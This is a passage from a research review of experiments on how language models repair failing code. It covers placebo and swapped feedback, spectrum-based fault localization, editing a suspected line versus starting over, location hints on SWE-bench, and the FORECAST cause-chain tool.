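| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Retry request only | 23 |
| Failed program, retry request and failed tests | 26 |
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 26 |

When the prompt included the failed program, the content of the feedback mattered. Models solved 22 pairs only with real test results and 7 only with generic bullets. Most of the harm came from including the failed program, since models solved 23 pairs with the retry request alone but 8 when the program was added. Real test results only brought the total back up to 26, the same as for fresh attempts.

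The two methods solved the same number of pairs, but each solved 20 that the other missed. Two separate batches of fresh attempts would also solve partly different tasks, so this difference alone is not a reason to combine the methods. There was no sign that the models merely fitted their code to the public tests. With real feedback, 26 of the 35 pairs that passed the public tests also passed the hidden ones, compared with 26 of 42 with fresh attempts.

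İşcan's later results weaken the case that the content of the feedback matters. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, the placebo came out ahead, 3 to 1. In new attempts on 69 near misses, where the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, real feedback solved just one more pair than the placebo. In *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a prompt with learned error patterns solved 10 of 40 hard cases and its placebo solved 12, although only public tests decided the score. The earlier lead of 15 is therefore a fairly strong result from one sample, but it has not yet been replicated in other samples.

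### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Verma reports no detectable benefit from the test details and İşcan reports a clear one, but the two estimates are close when expressed as rates. Verma's three main models failed about 426 tasks on the first attempt. They solved about 13 more of these with test output than with the bare notice, or 3 per 100. İşcan's lead of 15 in 290 is about 5 per 100, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 8.8. Test output did better than the bare notice in five of Verma's six configurations and tied in the other. None of the five differences is convincing alone, but all are in the same direction as İşcan's result. Both studies are consistent with a small benefit from the test details.

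If the benefit really was larger in İşcan's experiment, several features of its design could explain this. Eight earlier failures remove the tasks that almost any retry would solve, and such tasks dilute a difference between two kinds of feedback. İşcan's prompts could include up to six failed tests. They also showed the best program so far, as judged by public tests passed, which gives the model a better draft to correct. The choice of placebo is a less likely reason, because İşcan also tested a condition close to Verma's bare notice, with only the failed program and the retry request. Real test results beat that condition too, 21:3.

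### Error messages from another problem

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a large test with swapped error messages. Their models wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step. A proof that Lean accepts is correct, so a wrong one cannot pass by luck. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with thinking mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in proofs. Each hard problem came with one fixed failed proof, and the model made four independent attempts at the next one.

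| Added to the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover 7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (fresh attempt) | 45 | 34 |
| Own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Own failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| Own failed proof and a swapped error | 27 | 12 |
| Failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |
| True error, no proof | 41 | 30 |
| Swapped error, no proof | 47 | 32 |

The swapped errors in the table resembled the true ones in type and approximate length. Qwen solved 13 more problems with the true error than with the swapped one when its failed proof was in the prompt, so it did use the content. But the true error again only undid the harm of showing the failed proof. Without the proof, a true error was no better than a swapped one. (This is perhaps unsurprising, since the message then refers to code the model can't see.)

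Most of Qwen's gain came from 50 problems on which the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. On these, Qwen produced 25 solutions with the true error and 15 with the swapped one. On the other 117 problems it produced 15 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance. In most of the 50 cases, the message named an identifier that Lean did not recognise. The compiler had therefore already provided most of the diagnosis, and the model had to identify that it was writing in the wrong version.

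DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from its true error messages. The names they flagged were valid in an older version of the Lean library, but developers have since renamed them. This may explain the result, since a message that a name no longer exists shows a model where the fault is but does not help correct it if the model has never seen the new name.

This experiment also gives the cleanest evidence on anchoring. Putting a failed proof of a different theorem in the prompt did little or no harm, so the damage doesn't come from seeing just any failed proof. When the prompt contained the model's own failed proof, Qwen copied it exactly in 16.6% of tries and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. With the other proof, these rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6%. Li and Li do not conclude that the copying causes the failures, since something else about the prompt could cause both.

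In a longer test on 11 problems, Qwen made up to 64 attempts per run. Self-repair succeeded 23.6 percentage points more often with true error messages than with swapped ones. Fresh resampling succeeded in 62.8% of runs, compared with 44.5% for self-repair with true messages, but with so few problems that gap could be due to chance.

The only test with swapped messages on ordinary code is very small. *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026) used two real bugs on which a model's own revisions had stalled. Generic and swapped feedback produced no improvement on either bug. The true error message raised the share of hidden tests passed from 14% to 47% on one bug, but was unreliable on the other. The researchers chose these bugs partly because the feedback conditions gave different results, so the experiment shows that the message's content can matter, but not how often it does.

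### When a bare notice is nearly enough

Stronger models often don't need the details in an error message to repair code. The benchmark *FeedbackEval* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a faulty Python program and one of four kinds of feedback, then counts how often a single repair attempt passes the tests. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on 394 tasks with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

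| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Bare notice | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Warnings from a code checker | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Comments by GPT-4o mini, posing as a human reviewer | 50.2% | 56.0% |

Test output beat the bare notice by only 3 to 4 points. The other two kinds of feedback contained more text than the notice and did worse, so extra text can distract or mislead a model. GPT-4o gained nothing from test output on HumanEval (78.7%, against 79.3% with the notice) but gained 6.4 points on CoderEval, whose tasks come from real projects and are much harder. The original study shows the same general ranking.

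The researchers also had GPT-4o mini plant faults in 50 Java programs and then repair them. With a logical fault in each program, it repaired 43 after a bare notice and 41 after test output. With faults that stopped the program from compiling, it repaired 46 after the notice and 47 after the compiler's message. The model may have recognised the faults easily because it had planted them, and the Java test messages contained little detail.

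The models may still have diagnosed the faults by rereading the code. That is easier here because many of the faulty programs in *FeedbackEval* are correct programs that a person or a model altered in one place. When a bare notice does as well as real feedback, either the model can't use the details or it doesn't need them. The first explanation probably fits the small models, and the second GPT-4o on easy tasks. This experiment can't settle the question because it has no fresh-attempt condition to show how many tasks the models would have solved without seeing the faulty program.

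### Feedback from tests the model wrote

Programmers often have no ready-made tests, so many agents write their own. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when these tests are wrong. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B each wrote ten tests per problem and used them to debug their programs.

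On HumanEval, 85% to 90% of the expected outputs in these tests were right. But a single wrong test can fail a correct program, and only 45% to 59% of the sets of ten tests were free of errors. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, 57% of GPT-4o's programs were correct but failed at least one of the model's own tests, while only 9% were wrong and failed, so most of the failure reports were false alarms. On medium problems, where more of the programs were wrong, true alarms outnumbered false ones by more than two to one.

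The researchers compared three kinds of feedback: a bare verdict that the program had failed, details of the failed test, and a trace of the variables during the run, with no verdict or expected output. The table shows the average share of problems solved on three benchmarks after one round of debugging.

| Model | Before | Bare verdict | Test details | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 71.1% | 68.9% | 71.4% |
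| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 73.8% | 69.4% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.7% | 60.7% | 58.9% | 63.3% |

Every model did worse when it saw the details than when it saw only the verdict. On HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests), Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 89.0% to 81.1% with the details and to 88.4% with only the verdict. This is a bad result for self-written tests, but it is evidence that models use the content of their feedback, because a model that ignored it would have done equally well in both cases. The models apparently changed correct programs to satisfy wrong expected outputs, so they followed the message without checking it against the task. A careful diagnosis would have allowed for the test being wrong.

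All four models did better with the trace than with the test details, and three did better than with no debugging, though the gains were about a point or less. A trace doesn't include an expected output, so it can't mislead the model about the right answer. The model has to judge from the task whether the values in the trace make sense, which is closer to diagnosis than matching an expected output is.

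### Are the models too weak to use feedback?

The main objection to the small-model results is that a 1.5-billion-parameter model may be unable to work out the fault from a failing input. If so, the placebo tests show a limit of that model, and a more capable model might gain a lot from the same message. Verma's shrinking penalty and the partial success of Qwen3.6-27B are both consistent with this objection.

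Results with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also point that way. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini kept improving over several rounds of execution feedback, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which aren't reasoning models, often levelled off after one or two. In *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote programs to solve equations from physics and engineering. With one of the three software libraries, its pass rate rose from 46.0% on a single attempt to 59.8% when it had three attempts and feedback. The feedback mostly helped with crashes, formatting problems and misused library functions, and much less with a wrong mathematical method.

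But the reported comparisons include neither a placebo nor fresh attempts, so extra tries could explain the gains. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) recommends a repeated-attempt control for this reason.

The content of feedback can matter a great deal when it is concrete enough. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a language model answer questions about which actions a machine must take, while a logic solver checked the answers. Final accuracy was 55.4% without feedback and 58.5% after generic rejections. It rose to 80.0% when the feedback identified the violated requirement, and to 98.5% when it also included a concrete situation in which the answer failed. This isn't code repair, but the generic rejections control for the effect of extra attempts, and the gap is far too large for that effect to explain.

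The experiment by Yen and colleagues comes closest to a placebo test for code on a recent frontier model, because one condition gave only a bare notice that the code had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better with test details than with the notice, so it clearly used the content, though perhaps only to learn what the task required.

A literature search up to December 2026 found no test of a frontier reasoning model repairing code with swapped or same-shaped placebo feedback, though one may exist. Li and Li cite work on coding agents by Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) in which more detailed type-error messages could improve corrections. So far, the finding that feedback content adds little applies to small open models on short Python problems, and extending it to current frontier models would be a guess.

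## Does editing the suspected line beat starting over?

In the most direct test so far, editing the suspected line did worse than starting over. Jha had three open models rewrite only the lines that the tests implicated, and they solved about a quarter as many programs as when they started over, partly because they often wrote the removed line again. But this test only covers repair in which the model fills a fixed gap. Targeted repair did better than starting over in two experiments that gave the model more freedom in how it edited the code.

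### How tests point to a line

*Spectrum-based fault localization* ranks the lines of a program by how closely running them goes together with failing a test. The "spectrum" is the record of which lines each test ran. The method needs no understanding of the task, only a set of tests of which at least one fails. *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018) describes it as one of the most popular ways for automatic repair tools to decide where to edit. These tools commonly rank lines with the Ochiai formula, which comes from biology:

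score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

Here *F* is the number of failing tests, *f* is the number of failing tests that run the line, and *p* is the number of passing tests that run it. The score is the geometric mean of *f*/*F*, the share of failing tests that run the line, and *f*/(*f* + *p*), the share of tests running the line that fail. A line gets the top score of 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does.

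Suppose two tests fail and both run the same line. If one passing test also runs it, the line scores 2/√(2 × 3) ≈ 0.82. If seven passing tests run it, the score drops to 2/√(2 × 9) ≈ 0.47. If only one failing test runs a line and no passing test does, the line scores 1/√(2 × 1) ≈ 0.71.

The version of `second_largest` patched to handle a repeated maximum as a special case illustrates the method. It passes on `[4, 1, 3]` and `[5, 5, 2]` but fails on `[5, 5, 5, 2]`.

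| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nums = sorted(nums)` | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| `if nums[-1] == nums[-2]:` | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| `return nums[-3]` | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| `return nums[-2]` | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula ranks `return nums[-3]` first, and changing that line to `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]` fixes the program. In the original two-line version, every test runs both lines, so their scores tie and show only that the fault is somewhere in the function.

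Such ties are common in short functions. *SemLoc* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The faulty version adds the maximum to each number instead of subtracting it. Every test with a non-empty list runs the same lines, but only the tests with large numbers fail. In the paper's collection of 809 real Python bugs, Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in 15.7% of programs, and in 22.9% the faulty line tied with at least half of the lines the tests ran. Yang, Zhu and colleagues chose bugs inside expressions, which are hard for this method, so it probably does better on bugs in general.

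The method was also designed for programmers, who can keep reading when the top-ranked line is not the fault. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, tested it on 120 faulty versions of small C programs, each with a single fault. Ochiai did better than the eight other formulas they tried, and a programmer reading down its ranking could skip about 80% of the code on average. The ranking is much less helpful to a repair loop that edits only the top-ranked line.

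More tests don't always improve the ranking. In the same experiments, adding failing tests improved it until there were about six, but adding passing tests improved it for some programs and worsened it for others. A passing test worsens the ranking when it runs the faulty line without triggering the fault, as the seven passing tests above did.

### How often the visible tests allow it

Jha found that, with the public tests, the method could be used on only 44 of the 488 failed programs (9.0%). To qualify, a program had to fail at least one test, and the lines tied for the top score could span no more than 60% of the program. The program also had to contain an unrelated stretch of code of the same length, for use as a placebo.

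The largest excluded group was the 212 programs that had passed every public test, so Jha repeated the check with a stronger test set that included as many as 80 of the benchmarks' extra tests per task. This time 177 programs qualified (36.3%), including 62 that had passed every public test. Ties excluded most of the rest.

The 9.0% depends on the benchmarks. The programs are short, so ties are frequent, and some tasks come with only a few public tests. A project with a large test suite and long, branching functions should give the method more information. But stronger models make fewer of the mistakes that visible tests catch, so this kind of loop may miss a larger share of their failures.

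### Three ways to spend 16 attempts

The main comparison used the 177 programs that the stronger tests could localize. They came from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Qwen3.6 27B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. For each failed program, the model that wrote it got 16 attempts in each of three conditions, all at temperature 0.8:

- **Fresh solution:** the model writes a complete program from the original task, without seeing the failed one.
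- **Suspected span:** the loop cuts out the lines with the top Ochiai score, and the model fills the gap between the code before it and the code after it.
- **Random span:** the loop cuts out an unrelated stretch of code of the same length, and the model fills that gap.

Editing a random span is a control that measures how often a small edit works regardless of where it falls. Jha found no earlier work on predicted fault locations that included both this control and an equal number of fresh attempts.

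| | Fresh solution | Suspected span | Random span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 10.1% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Programs solved within 16 attempts | 49 | 12 | 2 |
| Attempts that returned the failed program unchanged | 10.2% | 48.9% | 41.4% |
| Distinct programs per attempt | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Fresh attempts passed more than twice as often as edits to the suspected span, and they solved four times as many programs. In the paired comparison, which covers 176 programs because one had no fresh attempts, 40 programs were solved only by fresh attempts and 3 only by edits. Editing did worse even though the stronger tests gave the localizer information that no real repair loop would have.

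The gap also grew with the number of attempts. Starting over solved 10.1% of programs with one attempt and 27.8% with 16, while editing the suspected span solved 4.3% and 6.8%. Of the 12 programs that these edits solved, six were solved on at least 15 of the 16 attempts, compared with only two of the 49 solved by starting over. So an edit to the suspected span tends to work nearly every time or never, and further attempts add little.

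### The model writes the same line again

Nearly half of the edits to the suspected span restored exactly the text that the loop had cut out. The prompt has a gap where that text used to be, so the model could not copy it and instead regenerated it from the surrounding code. This resembles the anchoring that Verma and İşcan found, except that here the anchor is the rest of the program.

When the suspected line is removed and the model fills the gap, it is likely to write the same line again. It wrote the failed program by choosing its most likely next token at every step, so the faulty line was already what it would write after the code above. Now it also sees the code below, which it wrote to fit that line. The test results are used to place the gap, but the model gets no description of what went wrong.

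Jha adds that the model repeats the suspected span most often because the surrounding code implies that span most strongly. This is less convincing, because the same model wrote the random spans in the same way and reproduced them in 41.4% of attempts, which is not much lower. The argument explains why a model filling a gap tends to repeat itself, but not why it repeats suspected spans more often than random ones.

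Earlier work found that models tend to write faulty completions when the code before or around the gap is faulty. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) had models finish programs whose opening lines contained a potential bug. On a version of HumanEval, their pass rates fell from 41–55% with clean opening lines to 0.5–3.1% with faulty ones. When they wrote the whole program themselves, they passed more often than with faulty opening lines, at 3.9–9.3%. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on completing code where programmers had once made a mistake. Of the bugs the models produced, 44% were identical to the historical one. The models may have memorised some of these, since the old code could have been in their training data. These are older models, and current ones may well detect a bug in the opening lines more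 often.

### Wider edits, changed programs and token prices

If repetition were the whole problem, then removing it should let the edits catch up. Jha tried this in several ways.

Counting only the attempts that changed the program raised the success rate from 4.3% to 8.5% for edits to the suspected span, from 10.1% to 11.3% for fresh attempts, and from 1.1% to 1.9% for edits to random spans. The gap between fresh attempts and suspected-span edits shrank from 5.8 percentage points to 2.8, so unchanged programs account for about half of it. This estimate is rough because dropping unchanged attempts also gives more weight to programs on which the model was less confident. Counting each distinct replacement once per program raised the suspected-span rate only to 5.6%.

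Jha then widened the gap by two lines on each side, using the 155 programs that had room for it. The median gap grew from one line to five, and the share of attempts that reproduced the removed text fell below 5%. Compared with the narrow gap, the wide gap raised the success rate per attempt by 4.9 points for Qwen3.6 and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder, but lowered it by 6.9 for Gemma. An adaptive version, which widened the gap only after the model returned an unchanged or repeated program, did at most 0.6 points better than always using the wide gap. It still did worse than fresh attempts, by 6.1 points with Qwen2.5-Coder, 5.5 with Qwen3.6 and 2.1 with Gemma.

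The wide gap is the more informative check because it nearly eliminated the repetition, and the edits still did worse than starting over. Something other than repetition must therefore be holding them back. The fault may lie outside the gap, or the program may need a different approach that a five-line change can't provide. Jha's data don't distinguish between these explanations.

A replacement for the suspected span averaged 21.7 generated tokens and a fresh solution averaged 371.1, so for the same number of attempts, fresh solutions use about 17 times as many tokens. But all 16 edits together used about 347 tokens, slightly fewer than one fresh solution, and solved only 6.8% of the programs, compared with 10.1% for the single fresh solution. Editing the suspected span is better only when the budget is too small for one fresh solution.

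This comparison favors edits in one respect, because it doesn't count prompt tokens, and the model has to read the whole program for every edit. The break-even point of about 370 tokens is also an average over very different tasks. Fresh solutions averaged between 119 and 1,213 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Jha did not run the methods under an actual token limit. Edits could in principle catch up if they had several hundred attempts, using the same number of tokens as 16 fresh ones, but their nearly flat curve makes that unlikely.

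### One model does not show the loss

Results differ between models, which the pooled figures don't show. The table also includes Mistral Small 24B, which Jha ran separately on only HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to see whether the result would hold in another model family.

| Model | Programs | Success per attempt, suspected span minus fresh | Solved only by edits : only by fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
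| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 91 | −7.1 points | 1:19 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51 | −9.1 points | 1:19 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34 | +2.9 points | 1:2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 62 | −11.3 points | 0:25 |

Mistral lost by the most even though it reproduced the removed text in only 26.0% of its attempts, about half as often as the others. This also suggests that repetition is not the full explanation. A fifth of its edits produced code that Python could not parse, but excluding them made the loss slightly larger.

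Gemma is the exception. It filled the gaps through an ordinary prompt, whereas the two Qwen models used special tokens, but the prompt format doesn't explain its result. Mistral also used the ordinary prompt, and when Jha reran both Qwen models with it, they still lost by 4.9 and 9.6 points, although the smaller loss was no longer statistically clear. The architecture might explain the result, since Gemma is the only mixture-of-experts model of the four, meaning that it uses only part of its network for each token. The result might also be chance. With 34 programs, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10.

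Editing the suspected span almost always fails with smaller models. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, about two thirds of the edited programs did not parse. Fresh attempts solved 71 of 263 programs, while edits to the suspected span solved one.

### Did the location help at all?

Edits to the suspected span solved 11 programs that random edits did not, and missed one that random edits solved. This comparison is the most direct test of diagnosis because the two conditions differ only in where the edit is made. If the difference is real, the test results identified places where a change was more likely to help.

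Jha treats the lead as suggestive, which seems right. The same approach led for all four models, with splits of 4:0, 4:1, 3:0 and 2:0, but no split is convincing alone. The pooled difference of 3.2 points per attempt was also below the five-point threshold Jha set before the experiment.

The evidence is weaker still for the 44 programs whose faults public tests could localize, which is the situation in a real repair loop. Edits to the suspected span passed 10.7% of the time, compared with 12.4% for fresh attempts and 4.5% for random edits. The split was 2:10 against fresh attempts and 7:1 against random spans, and neither result is significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Editing the suspected line was nearly as successful per attempt as starting over, but fresh attempts solved more programs overall, probably because they varied more.

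Jha does not report how often the suspected span contained the fault, so some of the loss may come from a poor localizer. Current models locate faults much better than Ochiai does. On the bugs collected by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 ranked the faulty line first in 92.6% of programs when it had the function, the tests and the error messages, and in 64.5% when it had only the function. If such a model chose the span to edit, the loss would probably be smaller, but a model given the correct location can still write the same faulty line again.

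### Filling a gap and editing freely

Programmers rarely ask a model to fill a gap without telling it what went wrong. They more often give it the whole program and a hint about where to look. *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a method that puts suspicion scores for statements into the prompt and asks the model to reason about the highest-ranked ones. The model can then ignore a bad hint, which it can't do when it can only fill in a gap. Location hints didn't reliably help the coding agents that Shi and colleagues tested, but those agents could search for the fault themselves.

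Free editing of a good draft can beat starting over. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on 27 kernels for Huawei's AI chips. Kernels are small programs that do a chip's heavy arithmetic, and all 27 compiled and ran but gave numerically wrong results. One run of a debugging agent using Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a much stronger model than those in Jha's study, repaired 18 of them. Three independent attempts to write each kernel from scratch solved 11. The agent solved 11 kernels that the fresh attempts did not, and the fresh attempts solved four that the agent did not.

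The debugging agent in that comparison had a library of known fixes for this type of chip, so the result doesn't measure repair alone. Without the library, it repaired 13 kernels. A fairer comparison uses Huawei's own tools for both jobs. Their debugging mode repaired 12 kernels in one run, while their generation mode solved seven per run on average and used more tokens. That single debugging run, which didn't use the researchers' own agent, did about as well as three fresh generation runs.

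The drafts may explain much of the difference from Jha's result. Sun and colleagues selected kernels that already ran, written in a programming language that models know poorly, so starting over discards a lot of work that was hard to get right. Jha's programs were mostly short Python functions, which a model can rewrite in a few hundred tokens. The debugging agents could also run the kernel, measure where its numbers went wrong and change any part of it over several rounds.

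*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage outside programming. The study recorded 536 failed runs in which teams of agents, all using DeepSeek-v4 Flash, tried to complete tasks on the web. Replaying a run up to a suspicious step and adding guidance there about what had gone wrong repaired 20.15% of the failures. The best method that restarted the whole task repaired 6.90%, even with three attempts. All runs used temperature 0, which limits how much fresh attempts can vary and so probably weakened the restarts. The agents could also change everything they did after the chosen step, whereas Jha's models had to fit their edit to the code after the fault, which they could not change.

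## Does repair improve when a correct diagnosis is supplied?

Models repair code slightly better when told where to make a change, and much better when they also get evidence of how the failure happens. In large projects, naming the right files raised the share of solved tasks by up to eight percentage points, while exact line numbers added almost nothing. Computed descriptions of how failing runs differ from passing ones raised the share by more than 20 points, but descriptions taken from a different bug had no effect.

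These experiments test whether a model can use a diagnosis, not whether it can produce one. In 2023, GPT-4 could use human-written explanations that were better than its own, but only on short programs.

### What a location is worth in a large project

Most of the newer experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the developers fixed that issue. It resolves the issue if its patch makes the developers' failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The two common subsets are SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues that people have checked, and SWE-bench Lite, which has 300.

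*Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) gave coding agents a list of files to start from but let them read and edit any other file. Three open models (Gemma 4 26B, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 35B) each worked on the 500 Verified issues without a hint, with files predicted by one of two small models, and with the correct files, meaning those changed by the developers' fix. On average, they resolved 44.7% of issues without a hint, about 49% with predicted files and 52.4% with the correct files. The small models' top-ranked file was right for only 61% to 65% of issues, yet their predictions produced more than half of the gain that the correct files did.

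When given the names of the correct files, the agents resolved 230 issues that they had failed without the hint, and failed 114 that they had resolved without it. A correct file name is unlikely to have caused 114 failures, so many of the changes, including some of the gains, are probably ordinary variation between runs. The net gain of 7.7 points is still far too large to be chance. Even with the hint, the agents failed 196 to 267 of the 500 issues, depending on the model.

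Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, went down to functions and lines. GPT-5-mini had one attempt per issue and no tools, so it saw only the code in its prompt. The researchers took all the faulty locations from the developers' patches and tried 61 combinations of files, functions and lines. The model resolved 3.6% of issues with no files and 56.2% with the files that needed changing. This jump is weak evidence about diagnosis, because without the files the model had to patch code it couldn't see. The effect of finer hints is more informative:

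| Model | Hint | Source of the location | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three open models, as agents | Files | Small model's prediction | 44.7% | 48.9–49.1% |
| Three open models, as agents | Files | Developers' fix | 44.7% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with the right files | Functions | Developers' fix | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, with the right files | Lines | Developers' fix | 56.2% | 56.4% |
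| GPT-5-mini, with the right files | Functions and lines | Developers' fix | 56.2% | 59.8% |

On average across all matched combinations, naming the faulty functions added nine resolved issues out of 500. Marking the exact lines added none on average, with results ranging from 12 fewer to 9 more. (The paper gives this average as −0.8, but its counts sum to zero.) Each combination ran only once, so differences of a few issues mean little.

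Showing the model related files helped more than pointing to the lines, and raised the rate from 56.2% to 60.6%. The best combination, at 63.4%, included related files, related functions and the exact lines. These figures are optimistic because the model that chose the related files was given the location of the developers' fix.

Townsend, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Fault localization Granularity*, also supplied locations from the developers' fixes. According to Jha's summary, function-level hints did best overall, but the best level depended on the task. *SweRank* (2025) reports an older result in the same range. The repair system SWE-Fixer resolved 21.0% of SWE-bench Lite when it chose the file itself and 25.9% when given the file the developers had edited. It had chosen the wrong file for 30% of issues, so if the whole gain came from those, supplying the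 right file led to a fix for only about one in six of them.

Giving a model the exact faulty lines doesn't make repair easy, even in short programs. In *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) collected 640 faulty C++ programs from the contest site AtCoder that each needed only a small fix. They identified the faulty lines from the contestants' own corrected versions and gave each model up to ten attempts with each of two repair tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 292 programs with one tool and 295 with the other, GPT-4o mini repaired 140 and 126, and Llama 3.1 8B repaired 50 and 11. More precise locations generally helped, but less so with more complex bugs.

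In the experiments with agents, extra attempts don't explain these gains, since predicting a file used a small fraction of the tokens of a repair run. But as Jha notes, the repository studies lack a control that gives the agent a random location, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from having the right file and how much from having any plausible place to start.

### How FORECAST builds a cause chain

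A location leaves out why the program fails. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a tool called FORECAST to supply some of that missing information. It compares passing and failing test runs and produces a *cause chain*, a short list of the points where they differ. It doesn't use a language model, and it works in four steps:

1. It runs the tests and records small facts about each run, such as which conditions were true, where the program set and used each variable, and which functions it called.
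2. It merges all the runs into one tree of function calls, which lets it compare passing and failing runs at the same point in the program.
3. At each of these points, it looks for the fact, or combination of facts, that best separates failing runs from passing ones. It also notes any function call that only failing runs make.
4. It drops weak and repeated facts, keeps at most ten of the rest, and lists them in the order in which they occur.

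The score in step 3 is the Matthews correlation coefficient, a standard measure of how closely two yes-or-no properties go together:

score = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*))

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of failing and passing observations in which the fact holds, and *c* and *d* are the numbers in which it doesn't. A fact that holds in every failing observation and no passing one scores 1, and an unrelated fact scores 0.

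The researchers illustrate this with a small program that evaluates arithmetic expressions. Its subtraction method adds by mistake, so `2 - 3` gives 5. Seven tests pass and two fail, one of which is `2 * (1 - 1)`. FORECAST finds 19 candidate causes, and four of them reach its threshold of 0.6:

| Order | What happens in the failing run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | While the program reads the expression, the condition `token == "+"` is false | 0.61 |
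| 2 | The function that reads sums and differences returns a result there | 0.61 |
| 3 | The multiplication method calls the subtraction method, which no passing run does | 0.66 |
| 4 | The multiplication method uses the left operand that the program stored earlier | 1.00 |

The first score comes from the parts of the expressions in brackets. The condition is false in one of two failing observations and in none of three passing ones, so the score is (1 × 3 − 0 × 1)/√(1 × 2 × 3 × 4) ≈ 0.61.

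The chain does not include the faulty line, because the passing test `1 - 0` also runs that line and gets the right answer by luck. But the third cause leads to the method that contains the fault. The fourth has a perfect score but is unrelated to the bug. It appears only because the failing test multiplies a plain number, while the comparable passing test multiplies a sum.

Smytzek and colleagues say that the chain is evidence, not proof. FORECAST never changes a value in a running program to see whether the failure goes away, so it can't show that one step causes the next. High scores are also easy to get. The typical issue in their experiment had one failing test, and 274 of the 300 chains contained a cause with a perfect score.

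### Results with five agents

FORECAST adds the chain to the end of the issue text, so it works with any agent that reads the issue. The researchers ran five agents on all 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, with and without the chain. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen3.5 27B, both with extended reasoning switched off.

Mini-SWE-agent is a stripped-down version of SWE-agent that uses only the command line. AutoCodeRover searches the code by class and function name, RepairAgent states hypotheses and tests them, and Agentless follows a fixed series of steps.

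| Agent | Can run the developers' tests | Haiku 4.5: without chain | With chain | Qwen3.5: without chain | With chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | No | 56.0% | 67.0% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| SWE-agent | No | 53.3% | 71.3% | 23.0% | 54.3% |
| Agentless | No | 29.0% | 56.7% | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| AutoCodeRover | Yes | 59.7% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| RepairAgent | Yes | 44.3% | 89.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
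| All five | | 48.5% | 70.9% | 31.2% | 56.1% |

Every agent improved with the chain, whichever of the two models it used. Counting each agent separately, Haiku 4.5 resolved 371 issues only with the chain and 35 only without it. Qwen3.5 resolved 387 only with the chain and 13 only without it. Repeated runs of the same set-up differed by at most seven resolved issues, so chance doesn't explain the gains.

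The patches also seem to be real repairs for the most part. One of the researchers compared two samples of 50 successful patches with the developers' own and judged 43 and 45 of them correct. (He or she knew which patches came from runs with the chain, so this check is weaker than a blind one.)

Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent might gain less, since it may be able to collect similar evidence with a debugger, or it might gain more by making better use of the chain. The experiment doesn't show which, and Smytzek and colleagues say the same about models that reason before they answer.

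### Why the swapped chain is the decisive control

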